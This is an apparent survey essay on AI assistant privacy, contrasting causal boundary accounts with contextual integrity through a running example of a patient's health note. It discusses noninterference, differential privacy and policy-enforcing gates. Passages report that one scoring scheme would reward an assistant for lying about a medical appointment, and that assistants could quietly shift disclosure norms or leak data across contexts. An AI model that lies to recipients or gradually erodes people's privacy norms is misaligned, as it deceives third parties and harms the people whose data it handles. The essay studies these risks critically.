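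By this measure, Ana's assistant should falsely tell her manager that she is going to the dentist. The score includes whether the recipient is satisfied, but not whether they were told the truth. It rewards leaving a guesser with little information, which is closer to counting bits than to following norms. Still, the experiment found that the more honest replies were weaker against follow-up questions, which raised the rate of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points when the assistant had been vague and 8.3 when it had left the fact out, compared with 3.9 when it had lied. If the assistant confirms Ana's appointment without saying what it is for, it should be ready for the manager to ask.

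### Finding agents and blankets

No comparable benchmarks exist for causal boundaries. Existing methods address the narrower tasks of finding which parts of a system make decisions and which parts form a blanket.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, took on the first. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but the ice is slippery, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

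0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. A stone that happened to slide right would go on sliding right. The method makes such changes one at a time and records which parts of the system adapt. From this it works out which variables are decisions and which are the goals that those decisions serve.

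This method could help distinguish choices from reflexes, since Critch's active boundary includes both. If the pharmacy moved and somebody told Ana, she would take a different route, but no change in the consequences would stop her leg from kicking when the doctor taps her knee. The method would therefore count the route as a decision and the kick as a reflex. It might also detect some interference. If a hidden device made Ana reach for her tablets regardless of their effect on her, her reaching would no longer adapt to that effect, so it would not count as her decision. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some settings and as manipulable as tools in others.

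The method has to start from a list of variables and a way to measure and change each one, so it cannot discover where Ana's skin is. Its answer also depends on how much of a system's history the investigator includes. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching on a heater that somebody had altered to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also objects that a modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper proposes a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is, which avoids a sharp line between agents and non-agents.

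Experiments of this kind are easy to run in a software simulation. To run them on Ana, an assistant would have to change the consequences of her actions to see how she reacted, which seems inconsistent with respecting her boundaries. It could instead tell her about a possible change and ask what she would do, but it would then be relying on conversation rather than a causal search.

The second task is to find blankets, which Beck and Ramstead's algorithm did by labelling the pieces of small simulated systems. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* writes out the equation behind it. Let *s* be the environment, *b* the boundary and *z* the interior, each summarised by a few numbers. The next state is a matrix times the present one, plus noise, and the matrix has the form

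| Influence on the next | from *s* | from *b* | from *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | allowed | allowed | 0 |
| *b* | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| *z* | 0 | allowed | allowed |

The algorithm assumes the two zeros that define the blanket, then looks for the labels that make them fit the data best. It will therefore produce a boundary even for data that contain no good one, so somebody has to judge the fit. The boundary here is also a single block, so an analyst would still have to separate Ana's actions from her perceptions to calculate infiltration and exfiltration in Critch's sense.

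Beck and Ramstead's classification is also of limited use for protecting people, because it sorts objects by how their boundaries behave. Two objects whose boundaries always behave alike belong to the same type, whatever is inside them. A perfect imitation of Ana would therefore count as the same type of thing as Ana, even if there were nobody inside it to harm.

Some of this work is moving towards engineering. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) proposes networks of "digital twins", software models that track physical machines. Each twin would regularly estimate the conditional mutual information between its internal state and possible boundary variables. Critch uses the same kind of quantity, but a twin would use it to decide what it could safely ignore, so that it needed fewer sensors and less communication. An assistant that used blankets this way would take Ana's sister into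 account only when she affected the task.

None of these methods appears to protect people's boundaries in any deployed system, and even on optimistic assumptions they are far from being able to. The successful demonstrations involve a handful of variables, or simulated particles whose positions are known, while infiltration and exfiltration are defined in terms of the complete state of a person and their surroundings.

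### One assistant in many contexts

Contextual integrity is easier to start applying, but AI agents challenge its central idea that social life divides into contexts with their own norms. Researchers noticed this difficulty before such agents existed. *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall, 2018) includes a survey, written with Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum, of computer science research that draws on the theory. The survey found that computer scientists were building for platforms that span several contexts and carry information between them. On such platforms, the expectations of two contexts can clash.

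An agent goes further than a platform because it moves information between contexts itself. Jenkins and colleagues point out that it may turn one instruction into actions across several services, in many contexts at once. In their example, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to the first one it contacts. The booking falls through, but that restaurant now has the address. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to sort out Thursday. It might move a meeting, book a taxi to the hospital, ask her sister to collect her and order her tablets. Four recipients in four contexts would each learn something, though Ana's one instruction mentioned none of them.

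AgentCIBench offers some evidence that agents leak information because they have so much material from different parts of a person's life available at the same time. Agents that received only a structured text description of the apps leaked about as often as agents that also saw the screen, although the samples were small. This counts against Goel and Gurevych's initial suspicion that items might leak because they appeared next to relevant ones on the screen.

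Ganesh and colleagues recommend keeping contexts apart by using separate deployments of AI for separate uses. They cite ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which isolate health-related conversations and manage their data separately. An assistant that saw only Ana's medical correspondence could not tell her manager anything, but it also could not move her meeting, and most people want an assistant because it can deal with both.

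The alternative is to label each piece of information with where it came from, as PrivacyFlow does. The doctor's note would then still be labelled a healthcare document wherever the assistant used it. This is probably better for Ana, but it makes labelling the hard part. Staab and colleagues traced 200 of the remaining failures to their origins. In 90% of them, the agent went wrong while rating the sensitivity of the information or while planning the task and recording the details of each piece, and later checks could not correct the error.

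### Norms that assistants help to make

The other difficulty would remain even if an assistant labelled everything perfectly. Jenkins and colleagues observe that agents help shape the settings in which people expect privacy norms to apply. Participants in their workshop disagreed about what follows. Some thought contextual integrity should be discarded because this new setting does not yet have well-defined norms. Others thought its basic intuition was sound and only the methods for applying it had to change.

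A small model shows how an assistant could move a norm while seeming to follow it. Suppose that people who write their own absence messages name the clinic 5% of the time, and that this never changes. Assistants copy the overall rate from the year before, but have a slight bias towards disclosure that adds two percentage points. If assistants write a share *s* of all messages, the overall rate *r* settles where

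*r* = (1 − *s*) × 5 + *s* × (*r* + 2), so that *r* = 5 + 2*s* / (1 − *s*)

The rate settles at 7% when assistants write half the messages and at 23% when they write nine in ten. If people also start to copy the prevailing custom, the rate never settles and rises by almost two points every year. An assistant never departs from current custom by more than two points, so a check for conformity would find very little wrong.

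Assistants could also change norms less directly. If they invented excuses, as the scores of Xiao and colleagues imply they should, managers would eventually stop believing messages about dentists, including the true ones. Requests for permission could also affect norms. Jenkins and colleagues recall that cookie banners taught people to click without reading. An assistant that asked at nearly every step would collect many approvals, which its developers might take as evidence of what people find acceptable.

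Nissenbaum's legitimacy test, which is whether a norm serves the purposes of its context, is a partial answer. The result depends on how the messages affect healthcare, so the 23% does not count as a justification. Some evidence of that effect is hard for assistants to alter. A manager's expectations may shift within a year, but employees who could lose a promotion over a diagnosis will still have a reason to avoid the clinic, and researchers could count the missed appointments. However, such evidence arrives only after the custom has done some harm.

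It is also uncertain whether an AI could apply the test by itself. The four evaluations above score agreement with norms that the designers supplied, so they don't show whether a model would recognise an established norm as illegitimate. A model learns what healthcare is for largely from text, and AI systems write a growing share of that text, so its idea of the purpose might shift as the practice changes. That is another reason for people to carry out the test themselves and repeat it regularly.

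A causal limit would not drift if its designers defined it by the effects of interventions rather than by what usually happens. If every waiting room had a hidden device that altered patients' decisions, people might come to accept it, but a rule against bypassing a person's senses would still forbid it. However, such a rule covers few of the ways assistants change norms. A message that names the clinic involves no infiltration or exfiltration, whether 5% of messages name it or all of them do. The assistants also change what managers expect by sending them ordinary emails, which reach managers through their senses.

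Causal methods may be more useful here for measurement than for drawing boundaries. A developer could introduce an assistant in some workplaces before others and compare how often absence messages name a clinic in each group. In the model above, with assistants writing nine messages in ten, the rate would be 5% in the group without assistants and approach 23% in the group with them, and the assistants would have caused the 18-point difference. The comparison would have to start early, because managers change jobs and take their expectations with them, so the assistants might soon have influenced every workplace.

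## Describing contextual norms with a causal model

A hybrid account of boundaries uses both causal structure and contextual norms. In the simplest kind, a causal model describes how information moves and what people can infer from it, while norms determine which movements are acceptable. Benthall developed the fullest version in the 2018 thesis that also contains the survey of computer scientists, and named the approach a year later in *Situated Information Flow Theory*.

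Benthall objects to the idea that information flows like water or oil, because what a message reveals depends on how it came about and what the recipient already knows. For the same reason, nobody can say in advance what data primitives mean. Yet an informational norm names a type of information, such as a diagnosis, as though each message had one fixed content.

### Causal flow and nomic association

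Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, identified a signal's content with the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends. Benthall calls this dependence "nomic", meaning lawlike, and represents it with Pearl's Bayesian networks. This separates two things that people commonly call information flow. The first is causal flow, in which one event influences another. The second is nomic association, a regular correspondence between two events that lets someone who knows about it infer one from the other, even if neither influences the other. A situated information flow is a causal flow together with the nomic associations it has because of its place in a larger causal structure.

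One example in the thesis is Alice's commute. Alice arrives at work on time if she sets her alarm early enough and traffic is light enough. Suppose she oversleeps one day in ten, traffic is bad one day in five, and either makes her late. A colleague who sees her arrive late should put the probability that she overslept at about 36%. If the colleague then hears on the radio that the roads were clear, the probability rises to 100%. The colleague can use the bulletin to work out that Alice overslept, even though it didn't mention her and the traffic had no influence on her alarm.

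In another example, Alice is a teacher who privately tells each pupil their rank in a test, with no ties. Bob learns that he came second and Eve that she came first. Eve can now infer that Bob was told he came second at best. Whether information about Bob flowed to Eve depends on what kind of flow we mean. The test results influenced both messages, but neither message influenced the other, so there was no causal flow from Bob's message to Eve's. The messages were still associated, and the strength of the association depends on the size of the class. If all orders are equally likely, Eve's message gives her about 0.05 bits of information about Bob's rank in a class of thirty, but the same message gives her a full bit in a class of two, where she can work out his rank exactly.

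Some privacy rules restrict information by its origin, and others by its topic. American health privacy rules define psychotherapy notes mainly by origin, as notes that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps separate from the patient's other records. European data protection law defines personal data by topic, as any information relating to an identifiable person.

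Benthall argues that designers can enforce rules about where data came from much more reliably than rules about what it reveals. Suppose cameras in an office building count people to control the heating. The designer can trace everything that has passed through a database of identified faces and keep it away from the heating controls. But the designer can't rule out that the photographs alone reveal who was there, because the same few people may come in at the same hour every day.

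For Ana's assistant, a rule about origin would be that nothing derived from the doctor's note may reach her manager, while a rule about topic would be that the manager must learn nothing about Ana's health.

### What a designer can guarantee

Benthall uses a model called the Embedded Causal System to prove which rules a design can enforce. It is a Bayesian network in which the modeller marks some variables as the system and treats the rest as its environment. Inputs are where the environment affects the system, and outputs are where the system affects the environment. The modeller then marks some inputs and outputs as protected and the others as ordinary.

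If the assistant is the system, the doctor's note is a protected input, while the manager's question and Ana's calendar are ordinary inputs. A letter to her specialist is a protected output, and the reply to the manager is an ordinary one. Benthall's first main result requires three conditions:

1. Inside the system, no open path connects the protected inputs to the ordinary outputs.
2. Only the environment directly causes the inputs, and the outputs directly affect only the environment.
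3. No output influences an input, and the observer has not seen any later effects of the outputs.

Under these conditions, somebody who already knows the ordinary inputs learns nothing more about the protected inputs from the ordinary outputs. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. In Ana's case it means that

I(reply; note | calendar, question) = 0

The condition about later effects is needed for the same reason that Alice's colleague could work out that she had overslept. Suppose the assistant books Ana a taxi because the note says she must not drive and the calendar shows a trip. If the manager sees the taxi bill, the bill connects the note with the calendar, even though the reply mentioned neither.

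A developer could meet the first condition by using two separate processes and keeping the note from the one that writes to the manager. A single language model with both the note and the manager's question in its context does not meet the condition, because any word of the note might affect any word of the reply. Telling such a model to be discreet may reduce leaks, as it did in Goel and Gurevych's tests, but it does not remove the causal path from the note to the reply.

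The proof also applies more easily to a single reply than to a conversation. If the manager writes back to ask what the appointment is for, the assistant's output has influenced its next input, which violates the third condition. This gap matters for an email assistant because the more honest ways of withholding a fact tend to fail when someone asks a follow-up question.

Benthall also shows how to write consent into the graph. In a sample specification, if a person's identifiable information is among the causes of an ordinary output, that person's disclosure agreement must be too. The assistant could then use Ana's note in a message only if her answer to a request for permission was also among the causes of the message. But a refusal would meet this condition if the assistant read it and slightly reworded the message before sending it anyway, so the specification also has to require the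 answer to be yes.

### What other people can still infer

Noninterference allows the assistant to reveal a lot. Suppose that half of patients like Ana have epilepsy, that the doctor's notes are always accurate, and that clinic visits appear in the calendars of 90% of patients with epilepsy and 10% of the others. The assistant, which hasn't read the note, tells the manager whether the calendar shows a clinic visit. The reply gives the manager, who doesn't know the calendar, 0.531 bits of information about the note, but it would give none to someone who already knew the calendar.

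Critch's exfiltration has the same limitation. Benthall therefore defines a stricter property, semantic security, which requires the reply to be independent of the note without holding anything fixed:

I(reply; note) = 0

Benthall proves that a system has this property if it meets the three conditions above and no open path connects the protected and ordinary inputs outside the system. Ana's case has such a path, because her epilepsy led to both the note and the clinic visits. Her assistant's developer can't remove that connection by rewriting the software.

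The thesis only conjectures that designers can never guarantee semantic security by themselves. For statistical databases, however, it credits Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor with proving that no designer can guarantee it against people with arbitrary outside knowledge. For example, if a hospital publishes that nine in ten patients at its Thursday clinic have epilepsy, a manager who knows that Ana goes there can infer that she probably does too. The inference would work just as well if the hospital had left her record out of the calculation.

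The developer could also mark the calendar as protected, and then the assistant would not name the clinic. But Ana's absences also depend on her health. If 90% of employees with epilepsy and 50% of the others miss a morning's work in a given month, learning whether Ana missed one gives her manager about 0.15 bits of information about her diagnosis. Full semantic security would therefore forbid the assistant from confirming that she will be away on Thursday.

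Workplace norms entitle the manager to know about the absence, even though it is weak evidence of illness. Benthall allows for this by letting the designer set a limit above zero on the bits that may leak. The mathematics doesn't determine the limit, and 0.15 bits may be acceptable when they come from an absence but not from a search of Ana's medical files. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge the related problem that appropriate flows can lead to inappropriate ones through inference.

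In the 2019 paper, Benthall concludes that restrictions on transferring data are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on information flow. A category such as "health information" must also be defined relative to a class of observers and what they can reasonably be expected to know. An engineer could bar Ana's assistant from forwarding the note to anyone at her workplace, then check a log to see whether it had done so. A ban on revealing her health would have to specify what observers know, for example whether the manager has seen her calendar.

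The advice also has the drawback that developers who adopt only easily enforced rules protect the note but neglect much of what Ana wanted to protect by keeping it private. The harder-to-enforce rule is still useful as a standard for judging the assistant, even if nobody can prove in advance that it will comply.

### Strategy and Cambridge Analytica

People also change what they disclose when they expect others to use the information. In one of Benthall's models, Alice decides how much to tell an expert, Bob, while an adversary, Eve, sees only the ordinary outputs of the system that Alice and Bob use. Even if the system is semantically secure, Alice's best rule for deciding what to reveal may depend on Eve's choices. Patients may therefore still be unwilling to confide in their doctors when the system is technically secure.

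Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla's *Regulatory CI* builds this kind of reasoning into a method for regulators. It uses multi-agent influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for people's decisions and payoffs. In its formal version of contextual integrity, norms are legitimate when people who follow them and otherwise pursue their own ends reach an equilibrium that achieves the purposes of the context. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

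In a simple game, Ana values treatment at 10 points and would lose 30 if her employer learned her diagnosis. She tells her doctor about her seizures only if the chance of her employer finding out is below one in three. If doctors inform employers half the time, she stays silent, so she gets no treatment and her employer learns nothing from the doctor. If confidentiality holds 95% of the time, she speaks and gets treated. The model supports Nissenbaum's argument that confidentiality serves the purposes of healthcare, but someone must first decide that treatment is the purpose and estimate how much a lost promotion would matter to Ana.

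Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla apply the method to Cambridge Analytica, which obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users through an app that collected information from survey respondents and their friends. They draw two diagrams of the situation. In the diagram of what users could see, a person chooses how to use social media, and an advertiser separately chooses which political advertisement to show. Neither needs to anticipate the other's decision.

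The diagram of what was actually happening has two more arrows. One runs from the user's personality to their activity on social media, and the other from that activity to the advertiser's choice. Personality also affects how people react to advertisements, so the advertiser could use the activity to choose a message that would work on that user. The best choice for each side now depends on the other's strategy, but the user doesn't know this and can't take it into account.

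An imagined committee of regulators and other interested parties decides that elections require voters to be autonomous, and counts this hidden dependence as a violation of autonomy. Its model predicts that if advertisers aren't using social media data, they should not earn more from people who use social media heavily. When monitoring finds that they do, the committee investigates. The correlation might have another cause, such as age, so investigating is more sensible than immediately imposing a penalty.

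The diagrams are useful because they show where the two parties' understanding differs, but they do not show that the difference is manipulation. Ana's doctor also infers her condition from what she says and then chooses advice that will affect her. What Ana should say depends on how the doctor will respond, and she may not understand every inference the doctor makes. The arrows could be much the same as in the advertising case, even though the doctor's use of the information is desirable under healthcare norms and the advertiser's is wrong under the committee's electoral norms.

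Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla call their diagrams simple and unrealistic, and acknowledge that regulators would struggle to get agreement on the norms, data from secretive companies and enough computing power for large models. Diamantis is more pessimistic, arguing that contextual integrity as a legal standard would systematically favour corporations that want people's data. An explicit model gives some protection against this, because critics can point to a missing arrow or an implausible payoff. But companies have more data than their critics and could afford to build more detailed models.

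### How much noise a norm requires

Some flows transmit a fact only approximately. An employer may want to know how many of its staff have a long-term illness without finding out which ones. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for this kind of problem, limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result. Its simplest form requires that changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Analysts usually meet this requirement by adding random noise.

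Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they have a long-term illness, and software on each employee's phone randomly reverses some of the answers before sending them. The company knows how often the software reverses answers, so it can correct the total. The table shows the results for three reversal rates. The third column assumes that yes and no are equally likely.

| ε | Answers reversed | Information in one person's answer | Typical error in the total |
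|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.002 bits | 316 people |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.16 bits | 30 people |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.996 bits | Less than 1 person |

At 0.1 the survey is almost useless, and at 8 the employer learns nearly everybody's answer. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, report that early theorists suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners have preferred values between 1 and 8. Calculating the trade-off doesn't settle which row the company should choose, but the norms and purposes of the workplace can help. If the company needs a rough total to plan its sick cover, and its managers are not entitled to individual diagnoses, a value near 1 looks much easier to defend than 8.

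Benthall and Cummings therefore add a transmission property to the informational norm. It describes how a technique changes information in transit, for example by adding a certain amount of noise. The transmission principle remains the normative part. The addition, which is separate from the one Datta suggested, also lets the theory cover statistics about many people at once. The original norm has one data subject and assumes that a fact is either sent or withheld.

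The main case is the United States census. The law requires residents to answer and forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify individuals, but the published counts must be accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. Before 2020, the Bureau protected people by swapping individuals or their characteristics between records. In 2020 it switched to differential privacy, after its own researchers found that most Americans could be re-identified from data protected by swapping.

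Swapping and differential privacy have the same description under the original five parts, since the Bureau sends the same types of information about the same residents to the same recipients, under the same laws. Only the transmission property distinguishes them. Benthall and Cummings cite research suggesting that swapping can't provide both accurate counts and enough protection, but they deliberately leave the choice of technique to experts. People still dispute whether differential privacy leaves the counts accurate enough. The wider framework helps them state what they disagree about, which is a modest but real benefit because the value of ε would otherwise look like a purely technical setting.

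### Turning policies into queries

Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) implemented this combination in *PIMENTO*, a system that answers questions about collections of documents such as hospital notes. A language model first translates the hospital's privacy policy into database queries that select the records each person may see. The database then enforces the policy without relying on a language model to judge what is appropriate. Sadia and colleagues prove that, if the translation is faithful, the queries permit exactly the flows that contextual integrity permits.

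Much depends on that assumption. The translations scored 68% for healthcare policies and about 90% for children's privacy policies on a measure that penalises both missing and mistaken rules. Still, people can inspect a translated rule before anyone uses it, which is harder with a judgement a model makes in the middle of an email.

PIMENTO also handles some inferences. If a policy lets someone see diagnoses but not whether a patient has HIV, the software detects that the first can reveal the second and withholds the diagnoses. This protects the HIV status, but a recipient with a good reason to see Ana's epilepsy diagnosis might lose access to it because of a rule about HIV. In this example, a diagnosis settles whether the patient has HIV. Ana's clinic visits only make epilepsy more likely, so a check for exact implications would not withhold them.

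The most original part is contextual differential privacy, which adds noise only to protect information that the person asking is not already entitled to see. In an example from the paper, removing the first, second or third patient would change the answer to a question by 10, 6 or 2 respectively. Ordinary differential privacy needs enough noise to hide a change of 10. If a junior doctor may already see the diagnoses of the first two patients, the noise only has to hide the removal of the third, a change of 2. This reduction in noise may disappear if the rules also require hiding the possible addition of an unknown patient with a larger effect.

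In tests where the person asking could already see 90% of the records, the new definition reduced the noise by 11% to 56%. Sadia and colleagues had to grant this access artificially because the policies in their tests did not produce suitable cases, so the size of the benefit in a real hospital is uncertain. The definition is an example of the hybrid because a norm determines which facts count as known in the mathematics.

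### Choosing the system and the norms

The hybrid improves on the bare list of five values because it can distinguish a fact someone sent from a fact someone inferred. Designers can also use it to find out, before they build a system, which norms they can guarantee. But it takes the norms as given. Benthall's thesis deliberately leaves aside when a privacy policy reflects society's norms, and the proofs work equally well for an unjust policy. If Ana's firm required the assistant to send every diagnosis to her manager and keep all complaints about managers from the personnel office, a designer could mark the complaints as protected and prove that none of them influenced any message to that office.

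Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, draw on the sociology of Pierre Bourdieu and Neil Fligstein to argue that the norms of a social sphere usually reflect the interests of its dominant group, which has to work to maintain them against challengers. They suggest that a technology company is such a challenger when it routes medical or family information through its own data centres, and that its new norms mainly serve its economic interests. On this view, a modeller who copies current norms into a causal graph may also be copying the outcome of a struggle for power. Benthall and Haynes recommend asking whom a context serves, which no calculation on the graph would answer.

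The modeller also chooses what counts as the system. Benthall notes that in healthcare it might be one hospital or a network of organisations. For Ana, it matters whether the system includes the company that provides her assistant. If it doesn't, a copy of the doctor's note on the company's servers is an output, and the designer must show that the norms allow it. If it does, the copy never leaves the system, and the same proof of noninterference can succeed even if the company's staff read the note. Critch's account had a similar problem with deciding whether the assistant was inside Ana's boundary.

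The graph may be hard to draw for an assistant that chooses its own tools. A designer who knows in advance that the assistant can send email and book taxis can include those paths, but the assistant adds another path if it signs up for a new service. PrivaCI, a site for research on contextual integrity, reports that participants in a 2026 symposium thought AI agents might require new ways of mapping information flows. Developers could limit the assistant to a fixed list of tools. The proofs would then apply for longer, but the assistant would be less useful.

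Companies are also better placed than Ana to draw the graph. As Benthall points out, those who collect data from many people can learn causal structure that no individual can see. The assistant's provider might discover that a certain pattern of late-night messages predicts seizures. Ana's messages would then reveal something to the provider that they don't reveal to her. She could hardly object to a flow she didn't know existed, so developers who use this hybrid should disclose which associations they have found and which data they transfer. Even then, the causal model would only describe what the norms permit, and would not by itself set a limit that the norms could not override.

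## A fixed minimum combined with contextual rules

If a causal model only describes information flows, every decision depends on the norms, even if those norms favour a powerful company or assistants have gradually changed them. A second kind of hybrid takes rules from both accounts. It is appealing because some ways of treating Ana would stay forbidden, whatever her workplace, her hospital or her assistant's provider came to regard as normal.

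### Three designs

The most direct design sets a causal limit that no norm may override and leaves everything else to contextual norms. The limit might forbid an AI from changing what someone does by a route that bypasses their senses. Switching on the hidden device in the waiting room would breach this limit even if the hospital's managers had approved the device. Healthcare norms would still determine who may read the doctor's note. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin suggests a similar limit, a minimal membrane that people might "specify or agree on" for each being humanity values.

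Norms could instead determine which of several causal boundaries counts. Evan Miyazono, of Atlas Computing, proposed this in a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. A human body may seem to have a single intuitive boundary, but people have to choose where one person's property or one town's authority ends. Culture, law and custom constrain that choice, so the results vary widely. Miyazono sees a practical advantage in letting developers build a system to match the boundaries the law already protects, instead of deriving them all objectively. Miyazono guesses that boundaries nobody has to choose may be enough to protect life, but notes hard cases, such as when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary.

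This design could settle some questions that measurement leaves open. A law could place Ana's nerve stimulator and phone inside her boundary and the assistant, which a company controls, outside it. Where the law draws the boundary can also change who counts as the victim. In the discussion of Lakin's post, somebody asked whether destroying a person's food sources would pierce their membrane. One participant replied that it might, if membranes extend to property. The objection was that the food belongs to a farmer, not to the person who would have eaten it.

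In the remaining design, a fixed gate between the AI and the information applies contextual rules to each flow. These rules are all norms, but the gate's position constrains the AI causally, because a model cannot disclose a record it never received.

### Privacy Conductor

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, describe such a gate for organisations whose staff use a language model to search internal documents. A "Policy Authority", which can be a person, a group or a regulation, sets the rules in advance. Each document has a label giving its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. When somebody asks for a document, the gate releases it to the model only if the request passes four checks:

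1. The person has an active role, such as nurse.
2. The role is valid in the context where they are using it. A doctor acting in an administrative context fails this check.
3. The role is on the document's list of permitted recipients.
4. If the document is about a particular person and is sensitive, the Policy Authority has assigned the requester to that person.

The wording of the request doesn't affect whether the gate allows it, so nobody can get access through persuasive phrasing. At Ana's hospital, the fourth check would let a nurse on her team read the note but refuse a nurse from another ward.

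Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on an imaginary clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible flows. The policy permitted 259 of them. With labels written by hand, the gate made no mistakes, but this only checked the programming, because the gate follows its labels mechanically. In the main experiment, language models wrote the labels. The table shows four of the seven configurations tested. The last column gives the number of decisions that changed when the same model labelled the same documents five times.

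| Model | Sensitivity correct | Recipients correct | Flows wrongly released | Flows wrongly refused | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |

The models were fairly good at recognising what a document contained but much less reliable at identifying who should receive it. Every wrongly released flow came from an error in the list of recipients. A majority vote over five runs didn't help much. For Sonnet 5, the vote wrongly released 66 flows, more than any single run.

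Thornton and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the documents. A doctor's note shows that it concerns epilepsy, but not which staff the clinic trusts with it, so a more capable model would not find the answer there either. This seems right for rules that a clinic could reasonably have set differently, although a model that had also read the clinic's staff handbook might do better. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the standard of correctness was a set of hand-written labels from limited expert annotation. Disagreement over labels can't explain why a model's own answers were inconsistent. Random sampling may account for part of the instability in the Claude models, which ran on default settings.

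A smaller experiment tested models without the gate on 214 information flows from American court cases about health privacy law. The most accurate model matched the courts on 87.8% of them, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A program that never prohibited anything but classified the other 194 flows correctly would have scored 90.7%.

Accountable people should write the policy, and software outside the model should enforce it. Even if the software enforces the policy perfectly, the policy itself can be bad. For example, the instructions for the labelling models assign clinical records to clinical staff and mention only public materials for patients. Taken literally, they would stop Ana from reading her own doctor's note.

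The gate would also need changes to suit a personal assistant, because the model inherits the permissions of whoever is asking. When Ana asks her assistant to answer her manager, the model can read all the email Ana can, so the note reaches the model and could end up in the reply. The developer would have to give the model the manager's permissions while it wrote to the manager. Thornton and colleagues also exclude anything the model repeats from earlier in a conversation, so the developer would have to ensure that the model writing the reply had not already read the note.

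### Conditions for coherence

An engineer can put two sets of rules into one system without making them fit together. Three conditions seem necessary for a coherent combination:

1. The two sets of rules never command incompatible acts, or a stated priority settles the conflict.
2. The priority has a reason that both accounts can accept.
3. Each set decides some case that the other does not.

The first condition is easy to meet if both sets contain only prohibitions, because an AI can obey them all by doing nothing. Conflicts arise when a norm requires something that the causal limit forbids, such as a compulsory blood test. The limit can also conflict with itself if it requires an AI to defend boundaries as well as respect them. For example, the only way to stop an attacker from stabbing Ana might be to injure the attacker.

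On the second condition, a supporter of contextual integrity might ask why an engineer's measurement should outrank a norm that healthcare has developed over centuries. One possible answer is that Nissenbaum asks evaluators to judge norms by the interests, values and purposes they serve, and anyone who could secretly alter those judgements could make almost any norm seem legitimate. Supporters of contextual integrity therefore have their own reason to forbid such interference, whatever the current norms permit. Critch has a reason too, because his account depends on people's decisions remaining predictable from the people themselves.

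This reason supports a narrower limit than protecting the whole membrane. A blood test pierces Ana's skin but doesn't affect her judgement, so the reason doesn't justify ranking her skin above a public health law. It also doesn't directly support a limit on exfiltration, because a scanner that reads her decision doesn't change it, although somebody could later use the reading to manipulate her.

The third condition rules out a layer that adds nothing. A causal limit would settle the case of the hidden device, which the theory of privacy does not resolve, and norms would settle what the manager may learn about Thursday. But if the contextual layer included every norm of healthcare, it would presumably forbid the device as well. The limit would then matter only where the norms were missing, mistaken or corrupted. That may be enough to justify it as a safeguard, even if it is redundant when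 the norms work.

Miyazono's design avoids direct conflict by using norms to choose the boundary and then causal measurement to check whether it leaks. Supporters of the causal account could accept this where several boundaries score equally well. Privacy Conductor avoids conflict more simply, because all its rules come from one policy. Its causal structure makes enforcement reliable but doesn't independently limit what the policy may permit.

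### Four test cases

The table applies the designs to four cases. The first column of results assumes a strict causal limit, which forbids both infiltration and exfiltration, even with consent.

| Case | Strict causal limit, norms elsewhere | Norms choose the boundary | Gate outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency surgery on an unconscious patient | Forbidden | Needs a separate permission to enter | Controls only the records the surgeon can obtain |
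| A brain scan the patient has agreed to | Forbidden | Needs a separate permission to read | Controls only who sees the stored scan |
| A doctor's legal duty to report a disease | Left to the norms, which require it | Allowed if the law makes reporting an authorised channel | Allowed once the policy lists the health authority |
| An established norm that permits covert influence | Forbidden only if the influence bypasses the senses | Allowed if the law draws the boundary to suit the norm | Not covered, unless the influence needs restricted records |

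Suppose Ana is brought in unconscious with a bleed in her brain, and the surgeon relies on an AI-controlled instrument. The operation counts as infiltration because it will change her brain without going through her senses. Her sister, the surgeon and the hospital all want the operation to go ahead, and Ana would too, but a strict limit on infiltration forbids the AI to help.

The AI could let her die without breaching the limit, since davidad holds that failing to provide a benefit does not pierce a boundary. A reader asked whether this holds even when a disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. A developer could instead tell the AI to minimise total damage to boundaries. That would permit the operation, but it could also permit killing one healthy patient to give organs to five others.

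The other designs don't solve the problem either. Wherever the law draws Ana's boundary, the surgeon has to cross it, unless the law counts the surgeon as part of Ana during the operation. That would reduce infiltration from the surgeon to zero, but it would also leave Ana with no protection if the surgeon were careless. The gate might even block a surgeon who needs her allergy record in an emergency. At the imaginary clinic, it correctly refused all 367 flows, out of 2,520, that involved somebody in a permitted role who had no assignment to the patient. A surgeon who had never met Ana would have no assignment to her either, so the policy would need an emergency rule to let the surgeon read the record.

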